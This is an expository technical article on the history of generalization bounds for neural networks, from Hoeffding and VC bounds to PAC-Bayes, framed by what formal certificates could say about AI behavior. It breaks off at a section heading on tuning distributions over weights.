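# Nonvacuous generalization bounds and what their history suggests about formal guarantees on AI behavior

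## What is a generalization bound, and when is it vacuous?

A generalization bound is a theorem that puts an upper limit on how often a trained model errs on new data. It belongs to statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when a rule fitted to a finite set of examples will keep working on further ones. Good performance in training proves little by itself, because a model can memorize every training example and still do no better than guessing on anything else. The limit is therefore the model's error rate in training plus a penalty for how much freedom training had to fit the examples.

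For many years, generalization bounds for neural networks were useless. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the outputs match the examples. Networks with millions of weights classified new images well, but the proven upper bounds on their error rates were above 100%. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) gave the first informative bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples, and other researchers have since computed such bounds for language models with billions of weights. This history bears on whether anyone can prove that an AI system will behave acceptably, because a limit on the error rate is about the simplest thing one could hope to prove about a trained network.

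### One fixed model and a fresh sample

Generalization theory assumes that examples come from a fixed, unknown distribution. Each example pairs an input with its correct answer. A loss function assigns each prediction a number from 0 to 1; in classification, the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The risk of a model h, written R(h), is its expected loss on a new example, which for a classifier is its true error rate. The empirical risk, r(h), is its average loss on the n examples at hand. When those are the training examples, the difference between R(h) and r(h) is the generalization gap.

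Only the empirical risk is observable. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, gives the example of a rule that always predicts "no rain", which might be wrong on 38 of 100 sampled days even though its true error rate is 50%.

How far apart the two numbers can plausibly lie is the subject of Hoeffding's inequality, which dates from 1963. For a single model, fixed before anyone draws the examples,

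P( R(h) ≥ r(h) + ε ) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

The proof starts by taking, for each of the n examples, the risk minus the loss on that example. These differences have mean zero and a range of width 1, and the proof bounds the probability that their sum reaches nε. For any positive λ, this is the probability that the exponential of λ times the sum reaches exp(nλε). By Markov's inequality (a nonnegative quantity reaches a positive threshold with probability at most its mean divided by the threshold), it is at most the mean of that exponential divided by exp(nλε). If the examples are independent, the mean factors into n separate means, each at most exp(λ²/8) by Hoeffding's lemma. The probability is therefore at most exp(nλ²/8 − nλε), which is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²).

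The middle step requires independence, and without it the conclusion can fail completely. Suppose one toss of a fair coin determines the loss on every example. The empirical risk is then 0 or 1 however large n is, while the true risk is ½, so the two always differ by ½. The theorem also requires new inputs to come from the same distribution as the sample. The textbook *Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of a language model trained on the Wall Street Journal and then applied to Twitter, where its accuracy may change dramatically although both are in English. Langford calls independent drawing from a single distribution the only unverifiable assumption in the theory, and the rest of the theory depends on it. Even his weather example satisfies this assumption only approximately, for days that are far apart.

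To use the inequality, call its right-hand side δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ r(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

This is the simplest form of the test-set bound. It applies whenever the n examples played no part in training or choosing the model. With 10,000 held-out examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(2.996 / 20,000), or about 1.2 percentage points. If a classifier errs on 3% of the test set, its true error rate is therefore at most 4.2%, with 95% confidence. The bound does not depend on the network's size or how it was built.

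Narrowing the margin takes far more examples than raising the confidence. Cutting δ from one in twenty to one in a million widens the margin only from 1.2 to 2.6 points, because δ sits inside a logarithm. Shrinking the margin to a tenth of a point at 95% confidence takes about 1.5 million examples, because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of n.

The confidence parameter δ is a probability over the draw of the sample; the risk itself is a fixed number. With probability at most δ, the sample makes the model look better than it is by more than the margin. When that happens, the bound is false, and nothing in the data shows this.

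For classification, the square-root formula is also more pessimistic than necessary. The number of errors a fixed classifier makes on independent examples follows a binomial distribution, and Langford computes the bound directly from that distribution. For the 38 errors in 100, the square-root formula gives a 90% interval from 26% to 50%, and the exact calculation gives 30% to 47%. The improvement is largest when the error rate is near zero. A classifier with no errors on 10,000 test examples has a true error rate of at most 0.03% at 95% confidence, which is about forty times smaller than the 1.2 points given earlier.

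### Why the training data need a different theorem

Although the test-set bound is simple and good, there are two reasons to want another kind. First, data held back for testing cannot improve the model. Langford notes that for some learning problems, training on the withheld examples would have reduced the true error from 50% to zero. This matters most when data are scarce, but even then, *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, 2021) found that the sharpest test-set bounds gave better guarantees than the training-data bounds it compared them with. Second, a held-out test shows that a network generalizes without explaining why. Computing a bound from the training data requires identifying some property of the network from which generalization follows.

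Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to the training data, because training picked the model to fit that data. If 1,000 classifiers answer the same ten yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, the chance that at least one gets all ten right is about 62%. Someone who picks that one and applies the inequality to its perfect score will wrongly conclude that it is a good classifier. The inequality holds for each classifier separately before anyone looks at the scores, but not for one picked because of its score.

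*Machine Learning* gives a starker example, in which a learner tries to predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or odd day. The learner sees n of the 2n students and can choose any table that assigns "even" or "odd" to each ID number. Some table fits the sample perfectly, but at least half of the students are not in the sample, and the table's predictions for them are right only half the time on average. The expected risk is therefore at least 25%, even though the empirical risk is zero.

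The repair is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Suppose training chooses among M models. Allow each of them a failure probability of δ/M, and the chance that the sample misleads about any of them is at most δ. The guarantee then covers all M at once, including whichever one training picks, and the margin becomes

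√( (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, attributes the new term, ln M, to learning which of M predictors is best. The term grows slowly with M. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, choosing among a thousand models raises the margin from 1.2 to 2.2 points, and choosing among a million raises it to 2.9. The same term applies when someone uses a held-out set to pick the best of several trained models, because the choice then depends on that set. But the margin can still be large if M grows exponentially with n. The birthday learner chooses among 2²ⁿ tables, so its margin is at least √(ln 2), or about 83 points, for any n.

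### Charging each model for its length in bits

The failure probability δ need not be divided evenly among the models. *Machine Learning* treats δ as a budget and gives each model h a share π(h). If the shares add up to at most 1, the union bound still holds, with ln(1/π(h)) in place of ln M, so models with larger shares get smaller margins. The shares must be fixed before anyone sees the data. Otherwise one could give the whole budget to the model that did best on the data, which would repeat the mistake with the coin-tossing classifiers and invalidate the bound.

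A natural way to set the shares is to fix a code for describing models, as strings of 0s and 1s, and to give a model whose description takes L bits the share 2^(−L). These shares add up to at most 1 if the code is self-terminating, meaning that no description is the beginning of another. To see why, toss a fair coin repeatedly and write down the results. The chance that the record starts with a particular L-bit description is 2^(−L), and it cannot start with two different descriptions, so the chances sum to no more than 1. Substituting the share into the margin gives the code-length bound, also known as the Occam bound because it favors simple models. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every model the code can describe,

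R(h) ≤ r(h) + √( (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) points out that a computer stores every weight to finite precision, so a trained network is a finite string of bits. The network can therefore be given a code, even though there are too many real numbers to list in one, and its file size can serve as the code length. Ordinary files are not self-terminating, so we add 2 ln L to the numerator to correct for this. The added term is small compared with the main one.

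A network with a million 32-bit weights, written out in full, has a code length of 32 million bits. Suppose it is trained on 60,000 examples, the size of the training set in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The numerator is then about 22.2 million, the denominator is 120,000, and the penalty is √184.8, or about 13.6. Even if the network makes no mistakes on the training examples, the theorem shows only that its error rate is at most 1,360%.

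For a penalty of 0.1, or ten percentage points, the numerator can be no larger than 1,200, which allows a description of about 1,700 bits. That is enough to store 54 of the million weights. Keeping all 32 million bits would instead require about 1.1 billion training examples. The penalty depends mainly on the number of bits per training example. It reaches 1, making the bound vacuous, at about 2.9 bits per example, and falls to 0.1 at roughly one bit for every 35 examples.

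So the obvious calculation uses a description nearly 20,000 times too long to give a nonvacuous bound. The theorem may still give one for a large network, because L is the length of the description of the one model that training produced. The formula does not depend on how many models the architecture could have expressed, a point Wilson emphasizes. A network with a million weights may have a description far shorter than 32 million bits, if someone can choose a suitable code in advance.

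A cleverer proof apparently couldn't get a much better bound from the same numbers. For any sample size, error count, confidence and share of the budget, Langford constructs a learning problem on which the exact binomial version of the bound is nearly tight. A much better bound therefore requires more information about the problem or the models. PAC-Bayes bounds, for example, cover a probability distribution over models instead of a single model, and can use the fact that many neighboring settings of the weights work about equally well.

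### Vacuous, nonvacuous and useful

A bound is vacuous when it is valid but uninformative. The 1,360% bound above is a correct theorem about the network, but it is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 100%, and a bound of 135% would be vacuous for the same reason. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) defines a vacuous bound as a trivial upper limit, and Dziugaite and Roy likewise count a bound as nonvacuous once it falls below 1.

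Some authors set a stricter threshold and call a bound vacuous unless it beats random guessing. Tossing a coin gives a 50% error rate on two equally common classes, so a guarantee of "at most 60%" is below 100% but doesn't show that the classifier is better than chance. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) also compares its bounds with random guessing. A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from a vocabulary of V tokens, and a uniform guess is wrong with probability 1 − 1/V. The usual loss for such models is the negative log₂ of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually comes next, measured in bits. This loss has no maximum to compare a bound with, so the natural reference is the uniform guess, which has a loss of log₂ V bits.

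Sample size alone can determine whether a bound is vacuous by this threshold. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports bounds for GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, for which guessing gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token. A calibration sample of 200,000 gives a nonvacuous bound of 14.84 bits, while a sample of 32,000 gives a vacuous bound of 20.11 bits.

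A nonvacuous bound can still be far from the true value. A model would incur a loss of 14.84 bits by guessing uniformly among about 29,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 for the uniform guess over the whole vocabulary. Nobody would use such a language model, and GPT-2 is far better than that. The first nonvacuous bounds for large image classifiers were also loose. Dziugaite and Roy proved error rates of at most 16% to 22%, while held-out data gave an upper bound of around 3%. Even these loose bounds were hard to prove.

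### Statistical and deductive guarantees

All the bounds so far are statistical. They use a sample to describe the distribution it came from, and they would hold even if no one could look inside the model. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes statistical certification for AI regulation, counts this and the ability to scale to very large models as the method's main advantages. However, the result can be no better than the sampling.

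A deductive guarantee is derived from the network's weights. For example, if a single unit computes 2x − 3y + 1 and replaces any negative result with zero, and x and y both lie between 0 and 1, then its output lies between 0 and 3. This is proved for every input in the range, including those nobody has tried, and it has no confidence parameter because it involves no sample. Formal verification tools chain such steps through whole networks. The standard example in the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a meeting funded by the US National Science Foundation, is ACAS Xu, a family of networks designed to keep unmanned aircraft from colliding with other aircraft. Researchers prove input-output properties of these networks, and for image classifiers they prove local robustness, meaning that no sufficiently small change to a given input changes the output.

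Whether a method is deductive or statistical doesn't determine whether its guarantee is worst-case or probabilistic, although the two usually line up the way the workshop report pairs them, with deductive methods giving worst-case guarantees and statistical ones giving probabilities. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, start from a known distribution over inputs and compute a guaranteed range for the probability that the network's output is safe. They deduce this range from the network's weights and the stated distribution. A test-set bound requires only independent draws from the distribution, not a description of it, but has a chance δ of being wrong.

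### Four questions to ask of a certificate

Alquier calls a computed bound such as "at most 12% error, with probability at least 99%" a numerical certificate. The word "certificate" is also useful for deductive results, provided the certificate includes its assumptions. We can judge any certificate by asking four questions.

- Which property does it cover? For the bounds in this section it is an average loss, in which a harmless slip and a disastrous one may count the same. A proof needs a specification, a precise statement of which behavior is acceptable, and the workshop report observes that properties which depend on meaning typically have no such mathematical form.

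- Which model does it cover? Often it is a stand-in, or proxy model. Dziugaite and Roy's theorem is about a network that draws its weights at random for every prediction. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) makes the same complaint about later results: a bound for the language model LLaMA 2 holds for a version with its weights rounded to 2 bits each, and may not hold for the original.

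- Which inputs does it cover? A statistical bound covers fresh draws from the distribution that supplied the sample, and a deductive proof covers the set of inputs written into it. The wording can hide a good deal. Lotfi and colleagues note that if the sample consists of passages drawn at random from a fixed collection of text, the guarantee is about further passages from that same collection. To say something about new documents, they have to treat each whole document as one example, which makes n much smaller than the number of tokens.

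- With what confidence does it hold? An error rate of 2% and a δ of 5% are different kinds of number, the first about the model and the second about the certificate. A company that certifies twenty models on separate samples at 95% confidence should be prepared for one of the certificates to be false, with no way of telling which.

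## Why did the classical bounds say nothing about deep networks?

The union bound needs a finite list of models, or a code that gives each model a share of δ. Theorists usually treat a network's weights as real numbers, so a single architecture (the arrangement of units and connections, before training sets the weights) contains infinitely many models. The classical solution, which goes back to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in 1971, is to prove that the empirical risk is close to the risk for all of them at once. A uniform convergence bound for a class of models is a number ε such that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample,

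|R(h) − r(h)| ≤ ε for every model h in the class

Like the union bound, this guarantee holds for whichever model training picks, so it doesn't require analyzing the training. But ε must then be large enough for the worst model in the class, even if training would never choose it.

### Counting patterns of answers

Even an infinite class of yes-or-no classifiers can produce at most 2ⁿ patterns of answers on n inputs, and two models with the same pattern have the same empirical risk. The VC dimension of a class, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern. Rules of the form "yes if x is at least t" have VC dimension 1, because no such rule gives "yes" for the smaller of two numbers and "no" for the larger. Once n exceeds the VC dimension d, the number of patterns grows roughly as n^d instead of doubling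 with each new input. The logarithm of that number replaces ln M in the margin, which gives a penalty of about √(d/n), apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

This works well for small models. A linear classifier with ten weights has a VC dimension of about ten, so 10,000 examples are plenty. For a ReLU network, whose units replace negative results with zero, the VC dimension is of order L·W·log W, where L is the number of layers and W the number of weights. Dziugaite and Roy list upper limits of 26 million to 187 million on the VC dimension of networks they trained on 55,000 images. Even the lowest limit makes √(d/n) about 22, a penalty of more than 2,000 percentage points. A sharper estimate would not help, because the VC dimension is typically at least as large as the number of weights. With 784 pixels per image, a first layer of just 72 units has 56,448 weights, already more than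 the number of training images.

### Measuring the size of the weights

VC dimension ignores both the actual inputs and how large the weights are. Rademacher complexity takes account of the inputs. Label each of the n inputs +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, find the model in the class that agrees best with these labels, and average the agreement over all possible tosses:

Rad = E[ max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

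Here σᵢ is the random label of input xᵢ. For classifiers that output ±1, a class that can match every labeling has complexity 1, and a class containing a single model has complexity 0.

Theorists also use the size of the weights by restricting the class to networks whose weights have a small norm, which is a measure of their size. One example is the path norm, which is computed by multiplying the absolute values of the weights along each path from an input to the output and adding up the products. For networks with L layers, D inputs of size at most 1 and path norm at most φ, the Rademacher complexity is at most 2^L · φ · √(ln(2D)/n), whatever the number of units. The resulting bound on the risk has a penalty of 2/γ times this complexity, plus a small term for δ. The training loss in the bound also penalizes correct answers that the network gives by a margin of less than γ.

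In Dziugaite and Roy's experiments, the path-norm bound was vacuous under ordinary training, although there had been good reason to expect it to work. Training starts from small random weights, and if it tends to keep them small, a huge network could behave like a member of a much smaller class. But for a two-layer network on 55,000 digit images, the penalty is below 100% only while the path norm is less than about 11 times γ. Ordinary random starting weights already made the bound vacuous, so Dziugaite and Roy made them 400 times smaller. The bound still became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass through the data, before the training error had fallen much below chance. When they forced the path norm to stay small enough for a bound below 100%, the training error settled at about 20% or 30%, and the bound guaranteed no better accuracy than guessing.

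In 2017 Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, and separately Neyshabur and colleagues, published bounds that use the spectral norm of each layer, the largest factor by which the layer's weights can stretch a vector. If a network stretches its inputs little and answers by a wide margin, small changes to its weights leave its answers alone, so a proof can treat many neighboring networks as one. For L layers of k units, the penalty in Neyshabur's version is of order

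(B · L · √k / (γ√n)) × (product of the spectral norms) × (distance from the starting weights)

where B limits the length of an input vector and the distance is relative to each layer's spectral norm. The product is the main difficulty. Five layers with a spectral norm of 3 each multiply the penalty by 243, and ten such layers by about 59,000.

### Networks that fit random labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) reported experiments that changed the study of generalization. The researchers trained standard image classifiers twice, once on the real data and once on a copy with random labels. They kept everything else the same, including the training settings. The classifiers still fit the random labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer, even though there was no pattern to learn. The table gives the accuracies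 on CIFAR10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, without added regularization (techniques meant to discourage overfitting).

| Network | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

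A larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels for ImageNet, which has more than a million images in 1,000 categories. Convolutional networks also fitted images made of random pixels.

These results show that a bound cannot be useful here if its penalty does not depend on the labels. On random labels, the Inception network has a training error of zero and a true error rate of about 90%, so a valid penalty must be at least about 90 percentage points, except on unlucky samples. VC dimension depends only on the function class, and Rademacher complexity depends only on the class and the inputs. A penalty based on either is therefore just as large when the labels are true, and the bound still allows an error rate of about 90%, although the network errs on only 14% of the test images. Zhang and colleagues make the same objection to uniform stability, which measures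 how much replacing one training example can change the trained model's loss in the worst case. It also does not depend on how the labels relate to the images.

Adding explicit regularization did not fix the classical account. Randomly cropping the images and penalizing large weights raised Inception's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%, and the network could still fit random labels with the weight penalty on, though AlexNet could not. A decade later, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) likewise rejects the idea that training confines networks to some simple effective class, because such a class would have had a high training error on random labels. The experiments do not rule out a bound whose penalty depends on the trained network or on the labels, as norm bounds do, provided the penalty is small on true labels and large on random ones.

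### Bounds that grow with more data

Norm bounds can also grow as training data are added, whereas a VC bound shrinks. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained five-layer networks on different amounts of MNIST data, stopping once a network classified 99% of its training images by a margin of at least 10. The test error fell as n^(−0.43), where n is the number of training images, but the product of the spectral norms grew about as fast as n. Both 2017 bounds therefore increased at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, ten times as much data divides the error by 2.7 and multiplies the bounds by nearly 5. The effect depends on the training settings. These networks updated their weights after every example, and the bounds scaled better with n when the batches were larger.

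Nagarajan and Kolter then showed that a better choice of class cannot always help. They built a problem where uniform convergence fails even for the smallest class that could be used, which contains only the models that the training method produces from typical samples.

Each input in their example has a short part that determines the label and a long part that is noise. A linear classifier starts with all its weights at zero and takes one training step, so its weights on the long part are the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each with the sign of its label. The classifier is right when its output times the correct label is positive. The short part contributes exactly 4 to this product. On a training example, the long part adds about 32, because the weights include a copy of that example's noise. On a new example, the noise is almost unrelated to the weights and adds roughly zero,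 provided the long part has many more coordinates than there are training examples. So the classifier is right in both cases. But if we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example, the long part contributes about −32, the total is about −28, and the same classifier gets all of them wrong.

The reversed data set is as probable as the original because the noise is symmetric. A uniform convergence bound may exclude a fraction δ of data sets, but it must exclude the same ones for every model. If δ is at most ¼, at least one data set remains together with its reversal. The classifier trained on the original has a risk near 0 but an empirical risk of 1 on the reversal, so ε must be close to 1. This makes the bound vacuous even though every model in the class has a low risk.

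The same thing happened in an ordinary ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Nagarajan and Kolter moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified all of the moved points, although its error on test points was small and kept falling as the training set grew.

The argument has a gap that matters for certificates, because the empirical risk on the reversed data in these examples is far above the true risk, and an overestimate is harmless to someone who wants an upper limit on the risk. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that a purely one-sided bound would escape their theorem. They reply that existing techniques are two-sided, and that even PAC-Bayes bounds, which look one-sided, are nearly vacuous in their examples. They also leave open whether uniform convergence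 might work for training with explicit regularization. Their result is compatible with the classical theory, in which a class is learnable only if uniform convergence holds. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that this requirement concerns learnability in general, while the puzzle about deep networks concerns one training method on one distribution.

### Moving the proof to a surrogate

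Setting the weights on the long part to zero would give a classifier with few weights, a low risk and a good bound. The difficulty is getting from there back to the original classifier. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, do this by splitting the generalization gap of a model h into three parts, using a surrogate model q:

R(h) − r(h) = [R(h) − R(q)] + [R(q) − r(q)] + [r(q) − r(h)]

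Uniform convergence has to handle only the middle part, the surrogate's own gap. Other arguments can deal with the differences between the two models.

Their clearest example uses inputs that are strings of bits. The learned classifier is wrong only on the strings made by flipping every bit of a training input. It almost never errs on a random input, but it misclassifies nearly all of the data set made up of these flipped strings, so uniform convergence fails as before. The surrogate discards the first k bits of every training input and redraws them at random for each prediction. This leaves the average risk unchanged and barely raises the training error, but it reduces the error on the flipped strings to about 2^(−k). With 1,000 training examples of 100 bits each, redrawing 20 bits is enough for their theorem to limit the expected gap to about 1.4 percentage points.

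So uniform convergence can be part of a good proof even when it fails for the trained model itself. However, building these surrogates requires knowledge that a user of a real network lacks. Redrawing the forgotten bits requires knowing the input distribution, and in a second example, on linear regression, the surrogate is trained on labels with the noise removed. Forgetting everything would not help either, because the equation would then only equate the gap with itself. Negrea and colleagues explain why some models generalize, but do not compute a certificate for a network trained on real data.

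### Do the bounds at least rank networks correctly?

A bound can be far too large and still be informative if it rises and falls with the generalization gap. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They chose seven settings, such as depth, width and learning rate, gave each three values, and trained a network on CIFAR10 for each of the 2,187 combinations. Repeats and a second data set brought the total above 10,000 networks. They computed 40 measures, many taken from bounds, and used rank correlation to check whether networks with higher values had larger gaps. A correlation of 1 means that a measure orders every pair of networks correctly, and −1 means that it orders every pair backwards.

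| Measure | Rank correlation with the gap |
|---|---|
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.54 |
| Distance from starting weights | −0.26 |
| VC dimension | −0.25 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 |
| Path norm | 0.37 |
| Sharpness, scaled to the weights | 0.48 |
| True gap with a little noise added | 0.71 |

The spectral-norm bound, among the most sophisticated of the classical results, tended to be larger for the networks that generalized better. The best measures were based on sharpness, meaning how easily small changes to the weights spoil the fit to the training data. Even a positive score can mislead, because a measure that used only a network's depth and was otherwise random would score 0.36, almost the same as the path norm. Jiang and colleagues therefore also varied one setting at a time and averaged the results, which gave the path norm 0.31 and the depth-only measure 0.11.

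Later work has been more critical. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) argues that averages hide failures, and for each of 24 measures it finds at least one set of conditions where the measure always predicts the wrong direction of change. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) reexamined the path norm, one of the better performers. For a standard image network, switching the training algorithm while keeping the learning rate fixed moved the path norm from about 100,000 to about 0.1 on small samples and changed how it varied with the amount of data, but the test error barely changed. They also found that a PAC-Bayes measure gave nearly the same values for three data sets of very different difficulty. A different PAC-Bayes bound ranked the data sets correctly. It starts from the probability that random weights fit the training data, but its calculation uses an idealized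 model of very wide networks and cannot reflect how training changes what a network detects in its inputs.

### What no bound of this kind can do

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that these failures are partly unavoidable, not just flaws in particular formulas. They call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true risk for every learning algorithm and every distribution. A bound that depends only on the hypothesis class, the trained model and the training data cannot be uniformly tight when the sample size is at most half the VC dimension. In many cases, it must be off by at least 12.5 percentage points.

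The birthday problem, with half of the students in the sample, shows why. Suppose one learner favors a particular table of answers, which happens to be the true one, and another picks at random among the tables that fit the sample. The first has a risk of zero and the second a risk of about 25%. Yet both can produce the same table from the same sample. A bound computed only from the table and the sample would then be the same for both learners, so it must differ from one of their risks by at least 12.5 percentage points.

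A generalization bound can still be inaccurate when it takes into account which algorithm produced the model. Gastpar and colleagues consider parity functions, which report whether the number of 1s among certain bits of the input is odd. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. A learner biased toward some parity functions succeeds when the true function is one of them. But a small sample can fit both one of these functions and some other parity function, and then the sample can't show whether the learner's risk is 0 or 50%. For deterministic learners of this type trained on at least six examples, any estimate of the risk will, on some distributions, be off by 25 percentage points or more at least 32% of the time.

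Neither theorem rules out a tight bound for a particular network. For example, a code-length bound holds for every distribution and is small whenever training finds a model with a short description. It is loose when a learner happens to output a correct lookup table with no pattern, but the theorem implies only that some such cases exist. Gastpar and colleagues note that one could reasonably not care about uniform tightness, since it is easy to check how tight a bound is for the model at hand. They recommend that anyone who proposes a bound state the distributions or algorithms for which it is meant to be tight.

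The classical theorems were true but loose because they had to hold for every model and every distribution. That includes networks that memorize noise and distributions with random labels, so the penalty had to be large enough to cover them. Nagarajan and Kolter's example shows that removing the unused models is not always enough, because the bound still depends on how each remaining model performs on data sets it was not trained on. The first informative bounds for large networks avoided both problems by giving a smaller penalty to models near a starting point chosen in advance, and by bounding the error of a randomized version of the trained network.

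## How did tuning a distribution over weights produce the first informative bounds?

The PAC-Bayes theorem, which David McAllester proved in 1999, extends the code-length bound to continuous weights. It spreads the shares of the failure probability over a continuous space and bounds the average error of a whole region of models. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", the usual name for a guarantee with both a margin and a confidence level.)

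### The theorem

The theorem uses two probability distributions over models. The prior P must be fixed before anyone sees the data, while the posterior Q can depend on the data in any way. Write R(Q) for the average risk of models drawn from Q, and r(Q) for their average empirical risk. Dziugaite and Roy use a version that John Langford and Matthias Seeger published in 2001. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n examples, for every Q at once,

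kl( r(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) ) / (n − 1)

The left side measures how far apart the two error rates are, treating each as the bias of a coin:

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is zero when p equals q and grows as they move apart. On the right, KL(Q‖P) is the average, over models drawn from Q, of the logarithm of Q's density divided by P's density. It measures how far the posterior Q is from the prior P. A badly chosen prior makes this term large and the bound loose, but the bound still holds.

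If P is a distribution over a finite list of models and Q always picks the same model h, the KL divergence is ln(1/P(h)), which is the penalty in the code-length bound for a model with share P(h). Spreading Q over several models can reduce the divergence. Suppose P gives equal weight to a million models, and a thousand of them fit the data well. The divergence is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, if Q always picks the same one of the thousand, but only ln(1,000), or 6.9, if Q chooses among all thousand uniformly at random.

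The proof uses the change-of-measure inequality. For any function φ of the model, the average of φ under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(φ) under P. Let φ(h) be (n − 1) times kl(r(h)‖R(h)). For one model fixed in advance, a calculation with the binomial distribution shows that exp(φ) has a mean of at most n over random samples (for n of 3 or more). Since P does not depend on the sample, the average of exp(φ) under P also has a mean of at most n. By Markov's inequality, that average is below n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. Substituting this bound into the change-of-measure inequality and dividing by n − 1 gives the theorem, because the kl of two averages is at most the average kl. The change of measure is the only step that involves Q, and it holds for every Q, so choosing Q after seeing the data adds no penalty beyond the KL divergence.

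The theorem bounds R(Q) by the largest p for which kl(r(Q)‖p) is at most c, where c is the theorem's right side. No simple formula gives this p, but a computer can find it in a few steps. A simpler bound is R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √(c/2). Like the square-root form of the test-set bound, it loses the most precision when the empirical risk is near zero.

### Noisy weights take fewer bits

The idea that a region of good solutions takes few bits to describe is older than the theorem. In 1993 Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, asked how many bits it takes to send a network whose weights can be imprecise. The sender and receiver agree on a prior P in advance. Writing out one weight w to within a tolerance t takes −log t − log P(w) bits. But if any value drawn from a distribution Q would do, the sender can use a stream of random bits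 to pick the value. Once the receiver has the weights and a record of the network's errors, they can reconstruct the training data's answers, rerun the training to recover Q, and work out which random bits the sender used. The receiver therefore also gets those −log t − log Q(w) bits, which can be subtracted from the weight's description length. The subtraction cancels the tolerance, leaving an average net length of KL(Q‖P) bits.

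With a Gaussian prior of standard deviation 1 and a posterior with the same mean, a weight that must be accurate to about 0.001 adds 9.2 bits to the KL divergence between the posterior and the prior. A weight that tolerates noise of 0.5 adds less than half a bit, and one whose noise matches the prior adds nothing.

Hinton and van Camp trained a network with 521 weights on 105 molecules to predict how effective each molecule was. On 420 other molecules, its squared error was 0.286 times the error from always guessing the average. Without noise in the weights or a penalty on their description length, the figure was 0.967. They did not compute a generalization bound, and they could not have used their penalty directly in one, because they fitted the prior to the weights during training and did not count the prior's own description length. The solution with the shortest total description did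 no better than guessing the average, and they avoided it only by phasing in the penalty gradually.

A year later Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, described the same effect geometrically. A minimum of the training error is flat, rather than sharp, if the error stays low throughout a large surrounding region. A flat minimum takes far fewer digits per weight to specify than a sharp one. Their training method searched for the largest box of weights with a tolerable error. On a noisy classification task where the lowest possible error was 9.27%, it came within 0.25 percentage points of that optimum in all ten runs, while ordinary training ended 1.10 to 1.37 points above it.

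### The first bounds, for networks with two hidden units

Langford and Caruana, in *(Not) Bounding the True Error*, combined noisy weights with the PAC-Bayes theorem in 2001. The title has "(Not)" in it because they bounded the error of a distribution over networks, and not that of any single network. They built the distribution by sensitivity analysis:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. For each weight, with all the others held fixed, find how much Gaussian noise it takes to lower the training accuracy by a set amount, either 1 or 5 percentage points.
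3. Adding all this noise at once does too much damage, so scale it down by a common factor until the total loss of accuracy is back to the set amount.
4. Estimate the noisy network's training error by drawing from it repeatedly, and apply the theorem.

They tested this on an artificial problem with 100 training examples and on the standard ADULT data set with 200. The networks had only two hidden units, but that was enough to overfit such small samples. The resulting bounds were below 100% and two to three orders of magnitude smaller than the best bounds for the original networks. The noise did little harm to accuracy, typically raising the true error on ADULT by about half a percentage point. The bounds were a weak guide to when to stop training. They were lowest after about 12,000 presentations of training examples on both problems, while the true error was lowest after about 6,000 on one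 and 18,000 on the other.

Dziugaite and Roy explain why sensitivity analysis does not scale to large networks. When a network has hundreds of thousands of weights, changing any one of them often barely affects the training error, so testing weights one at a time can't show which ones matter more than others.

### Tuning the distribution against the bound

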